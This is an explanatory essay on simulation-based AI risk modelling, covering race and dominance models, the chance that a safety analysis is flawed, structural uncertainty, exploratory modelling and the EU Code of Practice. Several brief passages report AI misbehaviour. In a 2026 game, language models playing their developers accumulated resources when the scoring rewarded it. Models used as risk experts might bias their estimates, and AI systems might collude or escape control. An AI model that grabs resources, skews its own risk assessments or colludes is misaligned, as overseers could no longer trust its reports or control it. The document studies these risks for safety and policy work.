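In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) models two economies that both have AI able to do almost any human work, to explore whether the leader's advantage fades or grows. The model tracks the gaps between leader and follower in technology quality, how widely the technology is used, hardware and sometimes capital. Better technology encourages wider use, wider use produces lessons that improve the technology, and the profits pay for hardware. The spread of technology to the follower and the time investment takes counteract this feedback.

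An invented example with two gaps shows how such a system can tip. Suppose the follower closes 10% of the technology gap and 20% of the usage gap each year by catching up, but each point of either gap adds 0.1 points a year to the other. Both gaps eventually shrink by about 4% a year. If each point adds 0.2 instead, both eventually grow by about 6% a year. The tipping point comes where the product of the two effects equals the product of the two catch-up rates (0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02), so neither effect alone determines the outcome.

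Sytsma examined four cases, varying whether capital adjusts quickly or slowly and whether hardware limits the use of AI. Sytsma then ran Monte Carlo simulations with thousands of parameter combinations drawn from wide ranges. The economies either converged or a modest lead grew into extreme dominance. Reinvested profits or learning from use could be enough to produce dominance, even without AI that improves itself. The follower gained much more by acting while the gap was small than by acting late. Late action could still delay or prevent dominance based on learning or investment, but had little effect once self-improving AI was driving it.

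The split into two patterns results partly from the model's assumptions. These include linear dynamics and constant parameters, and in a linear model gaps generally either stabilise or grow without limit. A real lead could grow for ten years and then shrink, for example because the leader's profits attract imitators. The benefit of acting early also follows largely from compound growth. The finding about multiple routes to dominance is more informative, since a government that watched only for self-improving AI would miss the others. Sytsma presents the results as describing structure under idealised conditions, not as precise forecasts.

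### Public harm and regulation as a brake

The RAND model does not include a public that might object to AI. In 2026, a small team built an SD model of AI governance that does, for activists and policymakers. In this model, greater AI capability leads to better tools and more investment, which increase capability further. It also causes harm and raises the risk of losing control of AI, both of which increase public grievance. Grievance leads to regulation that slows or halts development, which completes a balancing loop. Activists help turn grievance into regulation faster, while industry lobbying obstructs this process.

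The team also built a much smaller model of how a limit can stop a process that feeds on itself. Two equations are enough to reproduce its main result:

growth of capability = a × (capability − limits)

growth of limits = k × (capability − limits)

Subtracting one from the other shows that the gap between capability and its limits changes at the rate a − k. If a is 0.5 a year and k is 0.4, the gap grows by 10% a year and capability rises exponentially. If k is 0.6, the gap shrinks by 10% a year, and capability levels off after rising by five times the initial gap. Political effort that raises k from 0.3 to 0.4 therefore slows the growth without stopping it.

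The team chose most of the numbers in the full model using their own judgement. Nearly every quantity runs from 0 to 1, and a capability of 1 means AI that can do everything a person can. The team drew on published research for the causes in the model, but they reconsidered its structure when the output seemed implausible, so plausible output is not evidence that the model is right. They had not yet tested how much the results change with the parameters.

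Critics of such models object that precise numbers make vague ideas look settled. The team replies that writing the equations instead exposed assumptions they had never examined. They consider the diagram the main product and use the simulation mostly to check that the diagram is consistent. That defence is reasonable, but it means the model is unsuitable for predicting whether a pause will happen. Politics may also be harder to forecast than technology. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that well-known predictions about AI have held up much better on capabilities than on politics and culture.

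The model also replaces sudden events with an average incident rate, so it can't distinguish a single shocking accident, which could change the law within weeks, from the same amount of harm spread over five years, which might change nothing.

### Developers who choose between speed and safety

*To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) uses an evolutionary model, a kind of ABM in which agents tend to copy whoever is doing better. Pairs of developers race for a prize, and each either takes safety precautions or skips them. Skipping them makes a developer faster by a factor s but creates a probability r that a disaster wipes out its winnings.

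If s = 1.5 and the race is short, with a prize that matters much more than income along the way, two careful developers can each expect half the prize, or 0.5 measured per unit of time. On the same measure, a reckless developer gets 1.5 × (1 − r) against a careful one, which gets nothing, and half that amount against another reckless one. With r at 50%, the reckless developer's payoffs are 0.75 and 0.375. Both developers do better when both are careful than when both are reckless, but each gains by being reckless whatever the other does.

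The effect of a rule that enforces safety depends on r.

| Risk of disaster (r) | Behaviour that spreads | Behaviour that pays developers best overall | Effect of enforcing safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Reckless | Reckless | Lowers their total payoff |
| 33% to 78% | Reckless | Careful | Raises it |
| Above 78% | Careful | Careful | Hardly needed |

The limits are 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s). Han and colleagues also found that, in slower races, encouraging risk-taking would raise the total payoff under some conditions.

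The first row counts only the developers' payoffs. If a disaster also does harm to everyone else equal to 99 times the value of the prize, recklessness reduces overall welfare at any risk above 0.33%, rather than 33%. Developers behave as before, because that harm does not affect their payoffs. Regulation then helps at any risk between 0.33% and 78%, so the claim that it can do harm applies mainly to disasters whose damage stays within the company.

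A proof of concept from 2026 replaced the equations with language models. Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek each played the company that had developed it. Over three simulated years, they could buy computing power, lobby governments or send messages to rivals. The models accumulated resources when the scoring formula gave more weight to resources, and showed more restraint when it gave more weight to a score for aligned behaviour. Since the designers chose those weights, this mostly shows that the models responded to the instructions they were given.

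### Comparing the models

Nearly all the models with feedback still have a tipping point when their assumptions change. The location of that point is much less certain, as in the model of crews under pressure. It depends on quantities that nobody has measured well, such as how fast ideas get harder to find or how quickly public anger turns into law.

In METR's simpler model, too, a modest acceleration requires a large increase in research labour. Labour's share of research in that model is between 0.12 and 0.35. If the exponents of labour and computing power add up to 1, doubling research output through labour alone takes between 7 and about 320 times as much labour. Cotra's figure for a doubling is a fourfold increase in each researcher's speed, which is equivalent to 16 times the staff by the square-root rule and so falls within that range. A survey that found researchers working twice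 as fast would therefore be weak evidence of a runaway loop.

The dates are much less robust, as the changes between versions of the AI Futures Model show. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* avoids part of this problem because it starts from full automation and models only what happens to software afterwards. Its results therefore do not depend on when automation arrives, but it cannot forecast that date.

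The models can also support opposite policies. In the RAND model, a country that is behind gains most by responding early. If it responds by developing AI faster, it is doing what causes disasters in Han and colleagues' model. The RAND model leaves out this danger because it assumes that AI systems work reliably, while each race in Han and colleagues' model ends with a prize, so that model cannot show the harm of falling permanently behind.

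### How catastrophe enters the models

None of these models simulates how an AI system would cause a catastrophe.

| Model | How it represents catastrophe |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model and METR's simpler model | Not at all; they give dates and speeds |
| RAND's two economies | Excluded, along with misuse and loss of control |
| SD model of governance | A risk that grows as capability outruns control, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
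| Han and colleagues' race | A fixed probability that the modeller chooses |
| Game between language models | Scores for prosperity and aligned behaviour, judged by other language models |

Lifland and colleagues warn that companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe, but this is their judgement, not an output of their simulation. In the racing model, r stays the same however the race goes. Real developers could lower it through safety research, or let it rise by allowing safety effort to erode, as happened in the simulations of NASA. To calculate r, a modeller would need to describe how an AI system comes to have dangerous aims, what access it has and which safeguards fail.

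## When the model itself may be wrong

Suppose a modeller managed to describe all of that, and the simulation gave a one in a billion chance of catastrophe. Rare-event techniques could make that figure very precise, but it would still be right only if the model was, and more computing cannot remove doubt about the model.

### The chance that the analysis is flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk analysis gives the probability of a disaster only on the assumption that the analysis is sound. The full probability has two parts:

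probability of disaster = (probability if the analysis is sound × chance that it is sound) + (probability if it is flawed × chance that it is flawed)

In their example, a safety report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. The report looks solid, with only a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw. If it is flawed, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw therefore adds a risk of one in a million, while the possibility that the report is sound adds almost exactly one in a billion. The total is about 1,000 times the report's figure, and 99.9% of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

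A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Journals retract about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but one statistical estimate is that they would retract 1 to 10 in 1,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Journals also leave many flawed papers unretracted.

A flaw can be in the calculation, the model or the theory behind it. The forecasting model for *AI 2027* had a bug in its calculations and also left out the computing power that experiments need. Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to estimate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, but his theory did not include the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody knew about yet.

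Safety analyses for particle colliders have the same weakness. One influential analysis put the chance that a collider in New York State would create a dangerous form of matter at less than 2 in a billion per year. The argument took about 30 steps, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of error in each would give a 0.3% chance of error overall. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva, but no long chain of human reasoning is that reliable.

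The New York collider's safety case turned out to have a gap. It relied partly on the fact that cosmic rays cause similar collisions and have not destroyed the Earth. But if they had destroyed it, nobody would be here to notice, so our survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Two researchers pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. They corrected for it and estimated the risk at less than one in a trillion per year, so a flaw in a safety argument need not mean there is any danger.

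### Using a guess to test a claim

The total risk depends heavily on what the risk would be if the report were flawed, which is itself a guess. These are the totals for a report that estimates the risk at one in a billion and has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed.

| Risk of disaster if the report is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
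| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |

The formula therefore cannot provide a reliable probability of disaster. Ord and colleagues reply that crude values are enough to test someone else's claim. Anyone who accepts the one-in-a-billion figure is assuming that the risk is well below one in a million even if the report is wrong, and that assumption needs its own justification. They applied this test to the Geneva collider. They supposed that society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The risk of destroying the Earth if the argument were flawed would then have to be below 0.15%, and they knew of no argument for a figure that low.

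A long safety record can sometimes provide the justification, because it limits how high the risk could plausibly be, even if the model left something out. US accident figures make a runway collision risk much above 2 in 100 million per take-off or landing unlikely, even if every runway simulation is wrong. NLR's planned line-up procedure had no such record, and neither does a new kind of AI system.

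A flaw in a model can make its risk estimate too high as well as too low. But an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall and a great deal of room to rise, so the possibility of a flaw matters most for claims of extreme safety. By contrast, if a model gives a 10% risk and has a 10% chance of being flawed, the total risk is 9.1% if the risk in the case of a flaw is 1%, and 14% if it is 50%.

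*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny, so doubts about the model can raise or lower them. It also argues that rough expert probabilities are unavoidable when doing nothing is one of the options.

### Different rules, same records

Structural uncertainty is doubt about whether a model contains the right causes and relations, as opposed to the right parameter values. Fitting the model to data often does not resolve it.

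Suppose the backlog in the benefits office stayed below 90 cases all year. One modeller assumes that staff always work at the same pace, and another that they hurry and make more mistakes once the backlog passes 100. Both models match the year's records perfectly. But after a surge to 120 cases, the first predicts that the backlog will clear in 20 hours, while the second predicts a permanent overload. Because the models differ only when the backlog passes 100, records from ten more quiet years would not help to choose between them, but records from a single week above that level could settle the question.

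A model's structure also includes how its inputs depend on one another. Suppose a cyberattack has five steps and an AI system succeeds at each one half the time. The whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time if the steps are independent, but 50% of the time if a single underlying ability decides all five. Most current AI risk models assume independence, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts. The paper describes this assumption as rarely justified, since an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it.

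Replacing the assumption takes a lot of work because any two inputs could be related. Ten inputs form 45 pairs, and the 168 parameters of NLR's line-up model form 14,028. Jackson and colleagues see this as a good reason to keep models small.

### Losses with no stable average

Some losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large ones are rare but still common enough to dominate the average. Suppose the probability that an incident costs more than x million euros is 1/x. One incident in ten then costs more than €10 million, and one in 1,000 costs more than €1 billion. The average cost keeps rising as the sample grows, because larger samples include worse disasters. It is typically about €9 million for 1,000 incidents and about €16 million for a million incidents.

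Real losses have an upper limit, so a true average exists, but it depends on that limit, which nobody has observed. Estimates of how often a loss exceeds a fixed amount do not have this problem and become steadily more accurate with more runs.

*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) uses Monte Carlo simulation to study a delivery business that adopts AI in its forecasting, warehouse and deliveries. Because data on AI failures is scarce, Perrier uses figures from similar technology. For example, a modeller can take the picking times of conventional warehouse robots and add a small probability of an extreme failure, drawing the size of the failure from a heavy-tailed distribution.

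The choice of risk measure then matters. Suppose a business has a 1 in 200 chance of losing €10 million and otherwise loses nothing. Its "value at risk" at the 99% level, the loss it has a 99% chance of not exceeding, is zero. Its "expected shortfall", the average loss in the worst 1% of cases, is €5 million. Perrier notes that expected shortfall gives a clearer picture of catastrophic outcomes.

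Expected shortfall is still only as reliable as the assumed probability of extreme failure, which experts set by judgement at first. Data improve that estimate slowly. Even 10,000 picks without an extreme failure are compatible, by the 3/n rule, with a probability of up to 3 in 10,000.

### Causes missing from the model

A simulation can show unexpected effects of the causes built into it, but it cannot reveal a cause that was left out. In 1954, American scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo nuclear test would yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Ord and colleagues explain that the designers understood the physics but had left out the reactions of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Varying the other values in their model would not have revealed the omission, however many times they ran it.

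The same thing happened on a smaller scale with the simulated drivers who always noticed the car in front. NLR's allowance for hazards outside its model helps, but it covers only hazards that somebody thought of.

AI risk models usually cover a limited set of scenarios. Participants in a workshop described by Jackson and colleagues warned that many current methods may therefore give only a lower bound on the total risk. A lower bound can be good enough for comparing two safeguards against the same attack, but it cannot show that the total risk is below a legal limit, because the missing scenarios could push it over. The problem is worst for loss of control of AI, because there are no past cases to suggest which scenarios to include.

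### Validation without a catastrophe

A model validated for one use may fail in another. The Chicago results support using the FDA's triage model to predict faster reports, but not earlier treatment. A modeller should therefore document the model's intended use, the data it was compared with and the conditions those data cover.

Jackson and colleagues describe a dilemma in modelling catastrophes: nobody can validate a model without outcomes to compare it with, but the model's purpose is to prevent those outcomes. One partial answer is to validate the model's components separately. Another, which Ord and colleagues suggest, is to check whether the model correctly predicts smaller and more common accidents.

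That check can miss the cases that matter most. In NLR's runway crossing model, lost pilots accounted for most of the collision risk, although other mistaken pilots were far more common. A model could match the common incidents well and still be badly wrong about the lost pilots.

Sensitivity analysis tests how much the result changes when the inputs change. If a large change in one input hardly affects the result, an error in that input matters less. Jackson and colleagues also recommend checking whether the ranking of the most important inputs stays the same when different experts supply the values.

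Modellers should vary inputs together as well as one at a time. In the earlier example of two competing economies, the gaps grow when the product of two effects exceeds 0.02. Both effects start at 0.1. Raising either one to 0.19 gives a product of 0.019, so the gaps still shrink. Raising both to 0.19 gives 0.036, and the gaps grow. A modeller who only changed one input at a time would conclude that the system was stable.

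### Several models

A second analysis helps if it would fail for different reasons than the first. Physicists gave three arguments that the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva was safe. The first was that any tiny black holes it produced would evaporate. The second was that black holes that did not evaporate would probably keep their electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have produced dangerous ones. The third was that dense stars would not have survived if such black holes grew quickly. The second and third arguments each cover part of the risk that remains if the one before is wrong.

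If two analyses each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 1,000,000. But if there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that they share a mistake, the chance that both are flawed is at least 100 times as high. Forecasts of AI progress that share a growth equation could fail together in this way.

Jackson and colleagues suggest averaging several models, as weather forecasters do. Forecasters can give more weight to models that have predicted well, because they can check forecasts against the weather every day. Nobody can calculate such weights for models of AI catastrophes. Comparing how policies rank in each model may be more useful. If two models' estimates of expected damage differ tenfold, but one safeguard prevents more damage than another in both, a regulator can act on that ranking, provided it does not come from an assumption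 the models share.

### Exploratory modelling

In exploratory modelling, analysts do not try to find the most likely future. They run a model under thousands of plausible assumptions to find out where a policy fails:

1. List the uncertain assumptions, including alternative rules as well as ranges of numbers.
2. Define failure, such as a backlog that never stops growing.
3. Run each policy under thousands of combinations of assumptions.
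4. Look for a simple condition that separates the failures from the successes.
5. Change the policy to remove the failures, and repeat.

The manager of the benefits office could compare two policies for a large backlog. Staff can work at their normal pace and close 60 cases an hour, of which 10% come back, or hurry and close 72 an hour, of which an unknown share come back.

| New cases per hour | Normal pace | Hurrying |
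|---|---|---|
| 48 | Backlog shrinks | Backlog shrinks if fewer than 33% come back |
| 57 | Backlog grows | Backlog shrinks if fewer than 21% come back |
| 63 | Backlog grows | Backlog shrinks if fewer than 13% come back |

Hurrying is better only if fewer than 25% of the hurried decisions come back, because the staff then permanently resolve more than the usual 54 cases an hour. The manager can use this result without forecasting demand. A short trial could show whether the share that comes back is above or below 25%.

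The proportion of runs that fail depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, so it is not a probability of failure. If new cases range evenly from 40 to 60 an hour and the returning share from 10% to 50%, hurrying fails in 49% of the combinations. If the returning share goes up to only 30%, hurrying fails in 16%, although the boundary between success and failure is the same in both sets of runs.

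Exploratory modelling deals with structural uncertainty better than a single calibrated model does, because analysts can include several rival sets of rules, though only those they have thought of.

### Combining simulation with other risk analysis

Simulation can supply numbers that an event tree lacks. In the benefits office, 1% of decisions are wrong when staff miss one misreading in ten. If a queue simulation shows that staff are overloaded on 3% of days, and staff miss four in ten misreadings on those days, the overall share of wrong decisions rises only to 1.09%, but the share on overloaded days is 4%.

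A fault tree works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. If a simulation shows that one fault can disable several safeguards, as NLR's line-up study did, an analyst can enter that fault in the tree once, as the shared cause of those safeguards' failures.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) discusses how to adapt these methods to AI, along with STPA, a hazard analysis based on Leveson's theory of accidents. STPA looks for unsafe control actions, such as an order to stop that comes too late. A simulation can then estimate how much delay is unsafe. STPA also gives modellers a list of causes to include in the model.

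Bayesian networks, which link events by conditional probabilities, are another option. Standard ones cannot contain feedback loops, so an analyst would have to simulate a loop separately and enter the result in the network. Jackson and colleagues mention ABMs as one way to represent attackers and defenders who adapt to each other.

Experts still have to estimate many of the inputs. Some researchers have begun to use language models in place of scarce human experts, but Jackson and colleagues warn that this is circular when the estimates concern the risks of similar models. A capable model might even have a reason to bias its estimates.

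### What the EU's Code of Practice asks for

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules have applied to new models since August 2025, and older models have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules since August 2026.

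The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Its requirements for analysing each risk include the following:

- *Model evaluations* test what the AI model can do and tends to do. Simulations are one of the suggested methods, alongside benchmarks and adversarial testing.
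- *Risk modelling* sets out how the harm could come about. Developers must build on written scenarios and use "at least state-of-the-art" methods.
- *Risk estimation* covers the probability and severity of the harm. The result can be a probability distribution, but a single word such as "moderate" is also acceptable.

The measure on risk modelling does not name a method. The chapter's glossary defines the state of the art broadly as the forefront of research that goes beyond best practice. Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what this means for AI risk modelling. A developer could therefore submit an ABM, but does not have to simulate anything. Yet the chapter lists several sources of risk that suit simulation, including interactions between AI systems, collusion between them and harm that sets off chain reactions.

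The Code requires developers to include a safety margin for uncertainty in the assessment when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. They might, for example, consider how accurate similar assessments have been, but there are no such past results for catastrophes. The chapter leaves the size of the margin to the developer, who has to justify it.

### What developers have published

By December 2025, twelve developers had published safety frameworks, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Some of these policies are older than the final Code, which appeared in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) lists an OpenAI version from April 2025 and an Anthropic version from May 2025.

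OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, is a more direct response because it serves as the company's public summary under the Code. It covers all four named risks. OpenAI (2026) says its earlier Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that many frameworks use similar methods, including threat modelling, adversarial testing and tests for dangerous capabilities, but set different thresholds and test at different intervals. Touzet and colleagues find that published risk estimates mostly measure what a model can do. To estimate the risk, a developer also has to consider who would misuse the model, which targets they would choose and how well those targets are defended.

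The results are also hard to compare. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* reports that developers use different methods, baselines and formats for biological risks. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* that developers also make unstated choices, such as what counts as safe and when to stop testing, and proposes a public taxonomy to make them visible.

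Before releasing an AI model, developers must send the EU's AI Office a report with the results of their risk modelling and their assumptions about how people will use the model. The public may see only a summary. The report must describe the foreseeable conditions under which the developer's case for accepting the risks would no longer hold. Exploratory modelling is well suited to finding such conditions. For example, a developer might find that human review of an AI agent's actions stops working once each reviewer receives more than a certain number of alerts an hour. The AI Office could then ask how many alerts each reviewer actually receives an hour, which is much easier to check than a claim that the risk is one in a billion.
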